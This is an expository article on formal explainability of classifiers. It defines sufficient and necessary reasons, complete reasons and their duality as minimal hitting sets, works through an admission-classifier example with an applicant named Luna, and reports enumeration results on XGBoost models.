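# Necessary reasons for a classifier's decision, and which feature changes the decision survives

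## Classifiers, decisions and what it means to survive a change

When a computer program rejects someone's loan application or admits them to a university, they may ask which facts about them could have been different without changing the decision. An admitted student's work experience may have made no difference, or it may have made none only because their grades were good, and without both they would have been rejected. Necessary reasons are one exact way to answer this question. A necessary reason for a decision is a smallest set of facts about the case that can change the decision if they all change together.

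The idea belongs to formal explainability, a branch of machine learning research in which an explanation is a provable statement about how a system behaves. Better-known explanation methods, such as LIME and SHAP, approximate a complicated system with a simpler one and offer no such proof. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) mentions an explanation of a bank's decision that fitted both a declined application and an approved one, which made it of little use to an applicant.

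### Classifiers as functions

A classifier takes a description of a case and returns one of a finite number of classes, such as "admit" or "reject". The input variables that describe the case are called features. A characteristic is a feature together with its value, such as "passed the entrance exam", and an instance is a set of characteristics, one for each feature. The classifier's decision on an instance is the class it returns.

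None of this depends on how the classifier computes its decisions. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that calculates the probability of pregnancy from three medical tests and answers "yes" when the probability is at least 0.90. The calculation is probabilistic, but three tests with two results each make only eight instances, so a table with eight rows could replace it. A table can also handle numeric features such as age, which has infinitely many possible values. A decision tree that compares age only with 18 and 40 treats all ages between neighbouring thresholds the same way, so three intervals can stand in for all the ages. The table always exists in principle, though with thirty yes/no features it has over a billion rows.

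The running example comes from Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*. A classifier decides who enters an academic program, using five yes/no features: passing the entrance exam (e), being a first-time applicant (f), having good grades (g), coming from a rich hometown (r) and having work experience (w). It admits exactly the applicants who satisfy this formula:

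(e or g) and (e or r) and (e or w) and (f or r) and (not-f or g or w)

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, wrote the same classifier in a more readable form. To be admitted, a first-time applicant who passed the exam also needs good grades or work experience. A repeat applicant who passed the exam needs a rich hometown. An applicant who failed the exam needs good grades, work experience and a rich hometown. The classifier admits 12 of the 32 possible instances.

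Luna passed the exam, has good grades and work experience, comes from a rich hometown and has applied before. Her instance is (e, not-f, g, r, w). Each of the five brackets contains something true of her, so the classifier admits her.

### Terms, clauses, implicants and implicates

A literal is a single characteristic, such as e or not-f. A term is made of literals joined by "and", and a clause is made of literals joined by "or". No feature appears more than once in a term or clause. The admission formula is five clauses joined by "and".

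A term is an implicant of a formula if the formula is true whenever the term is. For example, "e and g and r and w" is an implicant of the admission formula because everyone with those four characteristics is admitted. The w is unnecessary, since "e and g and r" is also an implicant. An implicant is prime if removing any part of it leaves a term that is no longer an implicant. The term "e and g and r" is prime because no two of those three characteristics are enough for admission.

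Conversely, a clause is an implicate of a formula if the clause holds whenever the formula does. "f or r" is an implicate of the admission formula because every admitted applicant is a first-time applicant or comes from a rich hometown. "f or r or w" is also an implicate, but w is unnecessary because the clause still holds for everyone admitted without it. "f or r" is prime because neither part can be removed, since some admitted applicants lack f and others lack r.

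A smaller formula, from Lindner and Möllney's *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, illustrates both notions. It simplifies to "x1 and (x2 or x3)". Its prime implicants are "x1 and x2" and "x1 and x3", the two minimal ways of making it true. Its prime implicates are "x1" and "x2 or x3", the minimal conditions that must hold whenever it is true.

### The definition of survival

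Take an instance x and a set S of features. The decision on x survives changes to S if the following holds:

for all instances y: if y agrees with x on every feature outside S, then class(y) = class(x)

The words "for all" mean that the features in S may take any values, in any combination, while the features outside S stay as they are. This includes changing only some of the features in S, or none of them. It also includes combinations that no real applicant could have, which matters when features depend on each other. Marques-Silva states the same condition by naming the features that stay fixed and letting all the others vary.

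For Luna, let S be {f, g}. She keeps e, r and w, so there are four instances to check: first-time or repeat applicant, with or without good grades. In all four, e satisfies the first three brackets, r the fourth and w the fifth. The classifier admits all four, so Luna's admission survives changes to {f, g}.

If S is {r}, the only possible change is that Luna does not come from a rich hometown. She is not a first-time applicant either, so (f or r) is false and the classifier rejects her. Her admission therefore does not survive changes to {r}.

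If a decision survives changes to S, it survives changes to every subset T of S. An instance that agrees with x everywhere outside T also agrees with x everywhere outside S, because S leaves fewer features fixed. Checking S therefore covers every instance we would need to check for T. So the four instances above also show that Luna's admission survives a change to f alone and a change to g alone. If a decision does not survive changes to a set, it does not survive changes to any larger set containing it. Since a change to r can get Luna rejected, her admission does not survive changes to any set that contains r.

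A decision can survive changes to each of two features separately but not to both together, so we cannot test features one at a time and pool the harmless ones. Luna's admission survives changes to {e}, because without the exam she still has good grades, a rich hometown and work experience. It also survives changes to {g}, as just shown. But it does not survive changes to {e, g}, because an applicant with neither the exam nor good grades fails the first bracket.

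### Sufficient reasons

Checking instances one by one soon becomes impractical, because ten yes/no features in S give 1,024 instances. Luna's case did not require checking every instance, because e, r and w together satisfy all five brackets whatever the values of f and g.

A sufficient reason for a decision is a minimal set of the instance's characteristics that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. Luna has four:

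- {e, g, r}
- {e, r, w}
- {e, not-f, r}
- {g, r, w}

Each of them is a prime implicant of the admission formula. The formula has two more, "e and f and g" and "e and f and w", but these describe first-time applicants and are not true of Luna. That is the difference between the two notions. Prime implicants belong to the classifier, and an applicant's sufficient reasons are the ones that fit that applicant. (For a rejection, the prime implicants are those of the negated formula.)

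A decision survives changes to S if and only if some sufficient reason for it contains no feature in S. Darwiche and Hirth proved this for yes/no features while asking when a decision depends on features such as gender or ethnicity, and their argument works for any set S.

If a sufficient reason lies entirely outside S, the decision survives any change to S, because the change leaves the whole reason in place and that reason guarantees the decision by itself.

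For the other direction, suppose the decision survives changes to S. By definition, the characteristics outside S together guarantee the decision, though they may include more than necessary. We can go through them one at a time and drop each one whose removal keeps the guarantee intact. What remains is a minimal set that guarantees the decision, so it is a sufficient reason with no feature in S. Checking single removals is enough because, as Marques-Silva points out, any set that contains a guaranteeing set also guarantees the decision. If no single characteristic can be removed, then no group of them can be either.

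Luna's four sufficient reasons make both earlier checks quick. Her admission survives changes to {f, g} because {e, r, w} contains neither f nor g. It cannot survive a change to r because all four reasons contain r. Checking every other set the same way shows that, apart from the empty set, her admission survives changes only to {e}, {f}, {g}, {w}, {e, f}, {f, g}, {f, w} and {g, w}.

The same equivalence can show that a decision survives changes to many of the features the classifier tests. In one of Marques-Silva's examples, a decision tree for tic-tac-toe positions has five yes/no features, and the instance follows a branch that tests all of them. The decision's only sufficient reason has two characteristics, so it survives every change to the other three features.

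Darwiche describes a more extreme case, a neural network that sorts images of 16 by 16 pixels into the digits 0 and 1. It correctly classified one image as a 0, and three white pixels were a sufficient reason for that decision. The decision survives any change to the other 253 pixels, including changes that leave nothing a person would call a zero. A decision can survive changes that ought to alter it, as this one fairly plainly does.

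### One set, every set of a given size, one change

"The decision would have been the same if those things had been different" can have at least three meanings, which are easy to confuse.

It may concern one named set of features. That is survival as defined above, and for Luna and {f, g} it covers four instances.

It may concern every set of a given size, as in "any two of these facts could have been different". This is much stronger, since for two features out of five it covers 16 instances: Luna's own, the five that differ from hers in one feature and the ten that differ in two. Her admission survives changes to four pairs of features, but it fails this test even at size one, because changing r alone reverses the decision.

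A survival claim may instead concern one specific change, which picks out a single instance. If Luna had not come from a rich hometown and had also been a first-time applicant, the classifier would still have admitted her, because the bracket (f or r) now holds through f and her grades satisfy the last one. Darwiche and Hirth have an applicant with exactly this profile, April, who is admitted. So Luna's admission survives changing r and f together, but not changing r alone. A decision can survive a larger change without surviving a smaller one inside it, which never happens with survival for sets. Knowing that a decision survives one specific change therefore doesn't show that it survives every change to the same features.

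When features can take more than two values, a decision can withstand one change to a single feature but not another. Marques-Silva uses a small set of rules that decides whether an animal is a dolphin from its gills, teeth, beak and length, where length is 3, 4 or 5. An animal with no gills, few teeth, a beak and length 5 is classified as a dolphin. It is still classified as a dolphin if its length changes to 3, but not if its length changes to 4. The decision therefore does not survive changes to {length}, even though it withstands the change to 3.

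If a decision survives changes to every set of k features, it survives changes to any particular set of that size, and if it survives changes to a particular set, it survives each specific change within that set. Neither implication holds in reverse. Luna's admission survives changes to {f, g} but not to {e, g}, and it survives changing f and r together but not every change within {f, r}.

### Where the terms come from

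Shih, Choi and Darwiche introduced sufficient reasons in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018), under the name PI-explanations, where "PI" stands for prime implicant. Darwiche and Hirth switched to "sufficient reasons" in 2020, and other researchers call them "abductive explanations", as *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes. In 2022 Darwiche and Ji used "necessary reasons" for the prime implicates of what they call the complete reason. The complete reason is the weakest condition that guarantees the decision and uses only the instance's own characteristics, joined by "and" and "or". Lindner and Möllney had already used the phrase "necessary reasons" in 2019 for the prime implicates of formulas that express ethical principles, and Darwiche and Hirth had used it in 2020 for something stricter.

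## Necessary reasons: the smallest sets of features whose change can alter a decision

Luna's sufficient reasons are the sets of characteristics that are enough to get her admitted. Her necessary reasons are the smallest sets of characteristics whose change could get her rejected. Both follow from a single formula, the complete reason, so we start there.

### The complete reason

The complete reason for Luna's admission is the weakest condition, built from her own characteristics with "and" and "or", that guarantees the decision. Luna also satisfies the admission formula, but giving the formula itself as the reason has two problems that the complete reason avoids. Darwiche calls that answer trivial because it would be the same for every admitted applicant. It would also mention being a first-time applicant, which Luna is not.

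"Weakest" means true of the most instances. The condition "e and not-f and g and r and w" guarantees admission, but it is true only of Luna. The condition "e and g and r" is weaker, since it is true of four possible applicants, and "(e and g and r) or (g and r and w)" is true of six. The weakest condition of all joins Luna's four sufficient reasons with "or":

(e and g and r) or (e and r and w) or (e and not-f and r) or (g and r and w)

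No weaker condition of the permitted kind guarantees admission. We can multiply out any such condition into terms joined by "or". If the condition guarantees admission, so does each term, and each term therefore contains a sufficient reason.

Writing the complete reason this way requires finding every sufficient reason first, and a decision can have exponentially many of them.

### Quantifying a characteristic

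Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, found a more direct route. They introduced an operation called universal literal quantification, which here means quantifying a characteristic. For a yes/no characteristic c and a condition A, it produces this new condition:

(A with c true) and (c or (A with c false))

An instance that has c satisfies the second part automatically, so it satisfies the new condition exactly when it satisfies A. An instance that lacks c must satisfy A both as it is and after gaining c. The operation therefore removes the instances that satisfy A only because they lack c, and keeps the rest.

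Darwiche and Marquis illustrate this with a lender that grants a loan under the condition "(h or i) and (not-d or g) and (not-d or i)". Here d means the applicant defaulted on an earlier loan, g that they have a guarantor, h that they own a home and i that they have a high income. Quantifying d leaves "g and i". A homeowner with a high income, no default and no guarantor gets a loan, but would not get one after a default, so the new condition excludes them. Someone with a guarantor and a high income gets a loan either way, so they still meet the new condition.

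When the condition consists of clauses joined by "and", a shortcut is to cross out the opposite characteristic wherever it appears. For the lender, crossing out not-d leaves "(h or i) and g and i". The clause "(h or i)" is redundant because i already satisfies it.

To obtain the complete reason for a decision, we quantify all the instance's characteristics, in any order, starting from the formula for the class it received. For Luna the steps are as follows:

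- Quantifying e crosses out not-e, which does not appear.
- Quantifying not-f crosses out f, so "(f or r)" becomes "r".
- Quantifying g, r and w crosses out not-g, not-r and not-w, none of which appears.

This leaves "(e or g) and (e or r) and (e or w) and r and (not-f or g or w)". The bracket "(e or r)" is now redundant, so Luna's complete reason is

r and (e or g) and (e or w) and (not-f or g or w)

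It is equivalent to the longer version above. Nine of the 12 admissible profiles satisfy it. Crossing out f removed the other three, which are first-time applicants who passed the exam, do not come from a rich hometown, and have good grades, work experience or both. The classifier would reject all three if they were repeat applicants, so their admission depends on being first-time applicants, which Luna is not. The other four steps removed no profiles, because this classifier never rejects an applicant for gaining an exam pass, good grades, a rich hometown or work experience.

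The operation must act on a characteristic, not on a whole feature. Quantifying the feature "first-time applicant" would require the decision to hold for both of its values, and we would have to cross out not-f as well as f. The condition would then exclude a repeat applicant who passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown but has neither good grades nor work experience, because the decision on this applicant depends on not-f. But the condition should include this applicant, because Luna also has not-f and {e, not-f, r} is one of her sufficient reasons.

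Darwiche and Marquis ended their paper by proposing a version for features with more than two values, which Darwiche and Ji then developed. For a characteristic "X = a" and a condition A, the operation now produces

(A with X = a) and, for every other value b, (X = a or (A with X = b))

Instances with X = a are unaffected. An instance with a different value of X is kept only if A would hold for it at every value of X.

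One of Darwiche's examples shows how demanding this is. A decision tree classifies people as "yes" or "no" by age and body-mass index (BMI). The result is yes for anyone under 18 with a BMI of at least 30, anyone from 18 to 39 with at least 27, and anyone aged 40 or over with at least 25. Consider a person of 42 with a BMI of 28, which fall in the intervals "40 or over" and "27 to 30". If we quantify the age interval, people under 40 remain in the set only if the result would be yes at every age, which requires a BMI of at least 30. If we then quantify the BMI interval, people outside it remain only if the result would be yes at every BMI, and nobody meets that condition. The complete reason is therefore "aged 40 or over, with a BMI from 27 to 30", which repeats the instance. It leaves out that an age of 25 would also give a yes, because 25 is not this person's age.

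### Luna's necessary reasons

Darwiche and Ji define the necessary reasons for a decision as the prime implicates of its complete reason. Luna's complete reason already consists of clauses joined by "and", so we can read off her necessary reasons, which are {r}, {e, g}, {e, w} and {not-f, g, w}.

The list is complete because every clause that the complete reason implies contains one of these four. Suppose an implied clause contained none of them, and take an applicant who fails that clause but is otherwise just like Luna. Each of the four clauses includes something outside the implied clause, and the applicant still has it. The applicant would then satisfy the complete reason while failing a clause it implies, which is impossible. Since none of the four contains another, they are the minimal implied clauses.

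Violating a necessary reason means changing the value of every feature in it. The table shows the result of violating each of Luna's necessary reasons while all other features stay the same.

| Necessary reason | Luna after the violation | Bracket of the admission formula that fails |
|---|---|---|
| {r} | no rich hometown | (f or r) |
| {e, g} | no exam pass, no good grades | (e or g) |
| {e, w} | no exam pass, no work experience | (e or w) |
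| {not-f, g, w} | first-time applicant, no good grades, no work experience | (not-f or g or w) |

The word "necessary" applies to the whole "or" statement. For {e, g}, Luna needs "e or g", meaning that at least one of the two has to stay. Neither is necessary by itself because, as we saw, her admission survives changes to {e} and changes to {g}. Even e, which appears in two of her necessary reasons, can change as long as she keeps both g and w. The only characteristic she needs by itself is r.

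Some decisions do not depend on any single characteristic. Luna is one change away from rejection, but an applicant who is just like her except for applying for the first time is not. For this applicant we cross out not-f instead of f, and the complete reason is "(e or g) and (e or r) and (e or w) and (f or r) and (g or w)". All five necessary reasons are pairs, so changing any one fact about the applicant would not affect the decision, but changing both facts in any of these pairs would.

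### Congruent decisions

Violating a necessary reason always alters the decision when every feature in the reason has two values, because there is then only one way to change them all. In general the guarantee is weaker than the table might suggest, and Darwiche and Ji express it using what they call congruence.

The decisions on two instances are congruent if the characteristics that the instances share are enough to guarantee the same decision on both. Suppose Luna had failed the exam. She would still share not-f, g, r and w with her actual self, and {g, r, w} guarantees admission, so the two decisions are congruent. Decisions can also be equal without being congruent. April, the first-time applicant without a rich hometown from the previous section, shares e, g and w with Luna. The classifier admits both, but e, g and w do not guarantee admission, since it rejects a repeat applicant with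 those characteristics and no rich hometown. April's two sufficient reasons, {e, f, g} and {e, f, w}, both include f, which Luna lacks, so the two applicants were admitted for different reasons.

Darwiche and Ji prove that an instance satisfies the complete reason for the decision on x if and only if its own decision is congruent with the one on x. The complete reason joins all the sufficient reasons with "or", so an instance that satisfies it has every characteristic in at least one of x's sufficient reasons. The instance shares those characteristics with x, and they guarantee the decision. Conversely, if the characteristics an instance shares with x guarantee the decision, they contain one of x's sufficient reasons, so the instance satisfies the complete reason.

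The nine profiles that satisfy Luna's complete reason are therefore the ones whose admission is congruent with hers. The three admitted profiles that do not satisfy it, including April's, are admitted for other reasons.

Congruence is not transitive. Luna's admission is congruent with that of an otherwise identical first-time applicant, because they share {e, g, r}, and that applicant's is congruent with April's, because they share {e, f, g}. But Luna's admission is not congruent with April's. A series of single changes can therefore preserve the reason for a decision at each step and still end with a decision made for a different reason.

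An instance must keep at least one characteristic from each of its necessary reasons for the new decision to be congruent with the old one. If it loses all the characteristics in one necessary reason, it no longer satisfies the complete reason. Either the decision changes, or it stays the same but the characteristics shared by the old and new instances no longer justify it.

### The smallest sets that break the guarantee

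The definition through the complete reason is convenient for calculation, but it says little directly about changing features. Darwiche and Ji prove that it picks out the same sets as a definition that does, the one Ignatiev and colleagues gave in 2020 for contrastive explanations:

a minimal set N of the instance's characteristics such that the characteristics outside N do not guarantee the decision

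The proof uses a lemma about any set N of x's characteristics, minimal or not. By this lemma, the complete reason implies "at least one member of N holds" if and only if the characteristics outside N do not guarantee the decision.

Suppose first that the complete reason implies the statement. Let y be an instance that differs from x on exactly the features in N. No member of N holds for y, so y does not satisfy the complete reason, and the decisions on x and y are not congruent. The characteristics that x and y share are exactly those outside N, so they do not guarantee the decision.

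For the other direction, suppose the characteristics outside N do not guarantee the decision, and assume for contradiction that the complete reason does not imply the statement. Then some instance y satisfies the complete reason although no member of N holds for it. The decision on y is congruent with the one on x, so the characteristics that x and y share guarantee the decision. These all lie outside N, so the full set of characteristics outside N also guarantees the decision, which contradicts the first assumption.

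Since the two conditions hold for exactly the same sets, they have the same minimal sets. Those are the necessary reasons.

For any necessary reason N for the decision on an instance x, some change to all the features in N, and to no others, alters the decision. The characteristics outside N do not guarantee the decision, so some instance that shares them with x belongs to another class. That instance must differ from x on every feature in N. If it differed on only some of them, changing that smaller set could alter the decision, and N would not be minimal.

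Second, changing only some of the characteristics in a necessary reason never alters the decision. Because the reason is minimal, the characteristics outside any smaller part of it still guarantee the decision. For example, one of Luna's necessary reasons is {not-f, g, w}. The classifier would still admit her if she were a first-time applicant without good grades, a first-time applicant without work experience, or a repeat applicant without good grades or work experience. It would reject her if all three characteristics changed.

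Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, restate the first fact in a way that makes its scope explicit. They define a violation as a change to exactly the features in the necessary reason, and at least one violation is guaranteed to alter the decision.

### Which sets of features can safely change

A decision survives changes to a set S if and only if S contains no necessary reason.

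If S contains a necessary reason, then changing only the features in that reason can alter the decision. Those features are all in S, so the decision does not survive changes to S. Conversely, suppose the decision does not survive changes to S. We can remove features from S one at a time, much as we did to find sufficient reasons, as long as changing the remaining features can still alter the decision. When no more can be removed, the remaining features form a necessary reason contained in S.

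The criterion gives nine safe sets for Luna. A safe set cannot contain r. If it contains e, it cannot contain g or w, which leaves {e} and {e, f}. If it does not contain e, it can be any subset of {f, g, w} except the whole set, which gives seven more, including the empty set. Her sufficient reasons gave the same nine sets in the previous section. The two tests must agree because the necessary reasons for a decision are the minimal hitting sets of its sufficient reasons, and vice versa.

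There are also nine profiles whose admission is congruent with Luna's, one for each set of features whose change her admission survives. Whether two decisions are congruent depends only on which features the instances share, so an instance that differs from Luna on exactly the features in a set S is congruent with her exactly when her admission survives changes to S. With yes/no features, there is only one such instance for each S.

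Under this criterion, a single necessary reason inside S proves that S is unsafe, but proving that S is safe requires knowing that the list of necessary reasons is complete.

### When a further change restores the decision

The first hard case arises when we change other features in addition to those in a necessary reason. Changing r alone gets Luna rejected, but changing r and f together gives her April's profile, which the classifier admits.

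To see why, we can work out the reason for the rejection in between. For a rejection we start from the negated admission formula, which Darwiche and Marquis write as

(not-e or f or not-r) and (not-e or not-f or not-g) and (not-e or not-f or not-w) and (not-g or not-r or not-w)

The applicant in between is Luna without a rich hometown, so her characteristics are e, not-f, g, not-r and w. Crossing out everything that is not true of her leaves "not-r and not-f". Her rejection therefore has two necessary reasons, {not-r} and {not-f}. Changing either feature reverses the decision, since changing r makes her Luna again and changing f makes her April.

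So the necessary reasons for Luna's admission describe changes from her actual application. Once one of her features has changed, the new application has its own necessary reasons, and a second change may restore the original decision. The two guarantees above allow this because one covers changes to exactly the features in a necessary reason, the other covers changes to only some of them, and neither covers changing other features as well.

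The survival criterion is unaffected. It correctly classes {f, r} as unsafe because the set contains {r}, and changes to {f, r} include changing r alone. For the same reason, if an applicant lost all the characteristics in a necessary reason, we can infer that the decision changed only if we also know that everything else stayed the same.

### When a feature has more than two values

The second hard case arises even when nothing outside the necessary reason changes. Darwiche and Ji describe a college applicant with an SAT score below 1450, a medium grade point average (GPA), a failed essay and a failed interview. GPA can be low, medium or high. The classifier rejects the applicant, and the rejection has two sufficient reasons:

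- {SAT below 1450, GPA = medium, Interview = fail}
- {Essay = fail, Interview = fail}

It has three necessary reasons:

- {Interview = fail}
- {SAT below 1450, Essay = fail}
- {GPA = medium, Essay = fail}

The first two can each be violated in only one way, and that violation reverses the rejection. The third can be violated in two ways, because a GPA that is no longer medium may be high or low. Passing the essay with a high GPA changes the decision, but an applicant who passes it with a low GPA is still rejected.

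The second rejection is not congruent with the first. The two applications share only the low SAT score and the failed interview, which do not guarantee rejection, since an applicant with both is still admitted with a high GPA and a passed essay. Neither of the original sufficient reasons applies to the second application, so its rejection must depend partly on something new, presumably the low GPA.

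With the essay passed and the other two characteristics unchanged, the applicant is rejected because their GPA is not high. It would be odd to give their medium GPA as the reason, since that suggests a low one might have helped. The complete reason cannot express "not high" because it may mention only the applicant's actual values. The quantification rule has the same effect, because an applicant with a low GPA satisfies the condition only if the classifier would reject them at every GPA, including a high one.

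The same thing happens with the 42-year-old whose BMI is 28. Age and BMI are each a necessary reason, but the decision changes only if the age falls below 18 or the BMI falls below 25. The 2026 paper *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* gives a similar medical example, in which the complete reason for a diagnosis includes a normal heart rate even though a high one would have supported the diagnosis equally well.

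The share of violations that alter a decision can be arbitrarily small. Ji and Darwiche give an example with two features, each with the values 1, 2 and 3, where an instance belongs to the class unless both features have the value 3. If both start at 1, the only necessary reason contains both features. It has four violations, and only the change to 3 and 3 alters the decision. With ten such features, only one violation in 1,024 would alter it.

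The necessary reason {GPA = medium, Essay = fail} identifies the right features for a rejected applicant to change, but not which new values would help. Stricter definitions fix this by letting a reason include several values at once, such as "GPA is low or medium", so that every violation alters the decision. The looser definition is still enough to determine which features are safe to change, because the survival criterion holds for features with any number of values. A set that contains both GPA and the essay is unsafe because one of the possible changes reverses the rejection.

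## How necessary and sufficient reasons determine each other

Luna's sufficient and necessary reasons gave the same nine safe sets of features because anyone who has the complete list of either kind of reason can work out the other list. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved this for classifiers in general in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), using hitting sets.

A hitting set for several sets shares at least one member with each of them. It is minimal if removing any member makes it miss at least one of them. For example, {a, b} and {b, c} have two minimal hitting sets, {b} and {a, c}. The set {a, b} also hits both, but it isn't minimal because a can be removed.

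The theorem has two halves:

- The sufficient reasons for a decision are the minimal hitting sets of its necessary reasons.
- The necessary reasons for a decision are the minimal hitting sets of its sufficient reasons.

### A proof from the definition of survival

Let X be a set of an instance's characteristics. By definition, X guarantees the decision exactly when the decision survives any change to the features outside X. We saw in the previous section that a decision survives changes to a set of features exactly when the set contains no necessary reason. So X guarantees the decision exactly when it shares at least one characteristic with every necessary reason, which makes it a hitting set of the necessary reasons. Since the sufficient reasons are by definition the minimal sets that guarantee the decision, they are the minimal hitting sets of the necessary reasons.

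Changing the features in a set N can change the decision exactly when no sufficient reason lies wholly outside N, that is, when N shares at least one feature with every sufficient reason. The smallest such sets are the necessary reasons.

Neither argument depends on how many values a feature has. For the rejected college applicant, the necessary reason {GPA = medium, Essay = fail} shares GPA = medium with one of the two sufficient reasons and Essay = fail with the other.

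### Luna's reasons in both directions

Luna's necessary reasons are {r}, {e, g}, {e, w} and {not-f, g, w}. Any set that hits all four must contain r. If it also contains e, it hits {e, g} and {e, w}, and it needs one more member to hit {not-f, g, w}. That gives {e, g, r}, {e, r, w} and {e, not-f, r}. If it leaves out e, it must contain both g and w, which gives {g, r, w}. These are her four sufficient reasons. (Multiplying out the brackets of her complete reason amounts to the same calculation.)

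In the other direction, r alone hits all four sufficient reasons, so {r} is a necessary reason. A minimal hitting set without r must hit what remains of each sufficient reason when r is removed, namely {e, g}, {e, w}, {e, not-f} and {g, w}. If it contains e, it also needs g or w. If it doesn't contain e, it needs g, w and not-f. Her other necessary reasons are therefore {e, g}, {e, w} and {not-f, g, w}.

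The decision survives any change to the features outside a sufficient reason. No other feature can be added to that set, because the features left fixed would no longer be enough to guarantee the decision. For Luna, the pairs are as follows.

| Sufficient reason | Features that can all change |
|---|---|
| {e, g, r} | {f, w} |
| {e, r, w} | {f, g} |
| {e, not-f, r} | {g, w} |
| {g, r, w} | {e, f} |

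Luna's other five safe sets are the smaller sets inside these four. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, point out a matching property of necessary reasons: the characteristics outside a necessary reason form a largest set that does not guarantee the decision. For instance, Luna's characteristics outside {not-f, g, w} are e and r. These two do not guarantee admission, but they would if we added any one of the other three.

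### Features that matter to a decision

A feature occurs in some sufficient reason exactly when it occurs in some necessary reason. Removing a feature from a sufficient reason leaves a set that shares no feature with some necessary reason. The full set shared a feature with every necessary reason, so that necessary reason must contain the removed feature. The same argument works with sufficient and necessary reasons swapped.

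*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) calls these features relevant and all others irrelevant. All five of Luna's features are relevant, but three of the five in the first section's tic-tac-toe example are irrelevant. Adding an irrelevant feature to a safe set always leaves it safe, because the sufficient reason that makes the set safe does not contain that feature.

A characteristic that belongs to every sufficient reason is a necessary reason by itself, as r is for Luna. Ignatiev and colleagues note that this helps even when a complete list can't be produced, because finding the necessary reasons of size one identifies every characteristic that all the sufficient reasons share.

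The duality can also expose a mistake in a list of sufficient reasons. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a classifier that predicts whether a user will read or skip a text. It predicts "skip" for long texts and for short follow-ups by unknown authors, and "read" for everything else. For a short text by a known author that starts a new thread, they give {short, new thread} as the only sufficient reason. If it were the only one, {new thread} would be a necessary reason, and turning the text into a follow-up would change the prediction. But the prediction stays "read" because the author is known, so the list is missing {short, known author}. The necessary reasons are {short} and {new thread, known author}, and their minimal hitting sets are the two sufficient reasons, {short, new thread} and {short, known author}.

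A decision can have far more reasons of one kind than of the other. For example, suppose a classifier tests ten pairs of characteristics and returns yes if at least one characteristic in each pair is present. An instance with all 20 has ten necessary reasons, one for each pair. It has 1,024 sufficient reasons, because each sufficient reason contains one characteristic from every pair, and there are 2^10 ways to choose them.

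### The original proof

Ignatiev and colleagues proved the theorem by restating the question in terms of contradictory constraints. For Luna, we write one constraint for each of her five characteristics ("she passed the exam", "she has applied before" and so on) and add "the classifier rejects her". These cannot all be true. We always keep the rejection constraint but may drop any of the other five.

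A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a smallest set of the droppable constraints that still contradicts the fixed statement. Passing the exam, having good grades and coming from a rich hometown together contradict rejection, but no two of them do. So {e, g, r} is a minimal unsatisfiable subset and also a sufficient reason. A minimal correction subset is a smallest set of constraints whose removal ends the contradiction. Dropping "she comes from a rich hometown" is enough, so {r} is a minimal correction subset and also a necessary reason.

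Researchers already knew that these two kinds of subset are each other's minimal hitting sets. The result goes back to Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis, which is about finding faults in a misbehaving device. A conflict is a smallest set of components that cannot all be working, given the observed behaviour. A diagnosis is a smallest set of components whose failure would explain that behaviour, so it must include at least one component from every conflict. Marques-Silva applies this theory to explanation by treating each feature as a component that "works" when it keeps its value, and a different decision as the observed behaviour. Conflicts then become sufficient reasons and diagnoses become necessary reasons. He admits that the translation may seem somewhat artificial.

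The direct proof is shorter, but the link to contradictory constraints let Ignatiev and colleagues adapt existing programs to explanations. Computer scientists had spent decades writing fast programs to find and list subsets of such constraints.

### Listing every reason

The simplest way to list all the sufficient reasons is to find every necessary reason first and then compute their minimal hitting sets. Some decisions have so many necessary reasons that a program following this plan would never reach its first sufficient reason. The main algorithm in the 2020 paper builds both lists together.

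In each round, the program picks a smallest set of characteristics that includes at least one from every necessary reason found so far and contains no sufficient reason found so far. It then uses a solver, a program that searches for instances satisfying given constraints, to check whether an instance with those characteristics can receive a different decision.

If no such instance exists, the candidate guarantees the decision. It must also be a sufficient reason, because the program would have tried any smaller guaranteeing set inside it first. If one does exist, the features on which it differs from the original contain a necessary reason. The program finds one by dropping features from this set as long as changing the remaining ones can still change the decision. For Luna, the rounds could go like this.

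| Candidate | Guarantees admission? | Reason found |
|---|---|---|
| empty set | no | necessary: {r} |
| {r} | no | necessary: {not-f, g, w} |
| {g, r} | no | necessary: {e, w} |
| {r, w} | no | necessary: {e, g} |
| {e, g, r} | yes | sufficient: {e, g, r} |
| {e, r, w} | yes | sufficient: {e, r, w} |
| {e, not-f, r} | yes | sufficient: {e, not-f, r} |
| {g, r, w} | yes | sufficient: {g, r, w} |

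After the eighth round, any set that hits all four necessary reasons contains a sufficient reason already on the list, so no candidates remain and the program stops. Both lists are then complete. If a necessary reason were missing, the characteristics outside it would not guarantee the decision. But they would hit every necessary reason already found, so they would contain a listed sufficient reason, which does guarantee the decision.

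Every round finds one new reason, so the number of rounds equals the total number of reasons. Each round can need several calls to the solver.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on six public datasets. For each dataset, they trained a classifier with XGBoost, a widely used program that adds up the scores of decision trees. Each classifier had 50 trees per class, and each tree applied at most three tests to an instance. The method listed every sufficient and necessary reason for all 17,811 instances.

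| Dataset and prediction | Instances | Sufficient reasons (average) | Necessary reasons (average) | Solver calls (average) | Seconds (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income over $50,000 | 5,579 | 9.4 | 11.9 | 88.4 | 1.4 |
| Lending: bad loan | 4,414 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 15.8 | 0.1 |
| Recidivism: reoffending after prison | 3,696 | 16.4 | 21.1 | 157.4 | 1.0 |
| Compas: reoffending | 778 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 27.3 | 0.1 |
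| German: credit risk | 1,000 | 59.2 | 66.8 | 748.2 | 16.9 |
| Spambase: spam email | 2,344 | 8.1 | 10.6 | 75.2 | 2.9 |

On every dataset there were more necessary reasons than sufficient ones, and the necessary reasons tended to be smaller. Their average size ranged from 1.4 to 3.6 features across the datasets, compared with 1.9 to 7.5 for sufficient reasons. Many necessary reasons contained only one feature, so changing a single feature could reverse many of these decisions.

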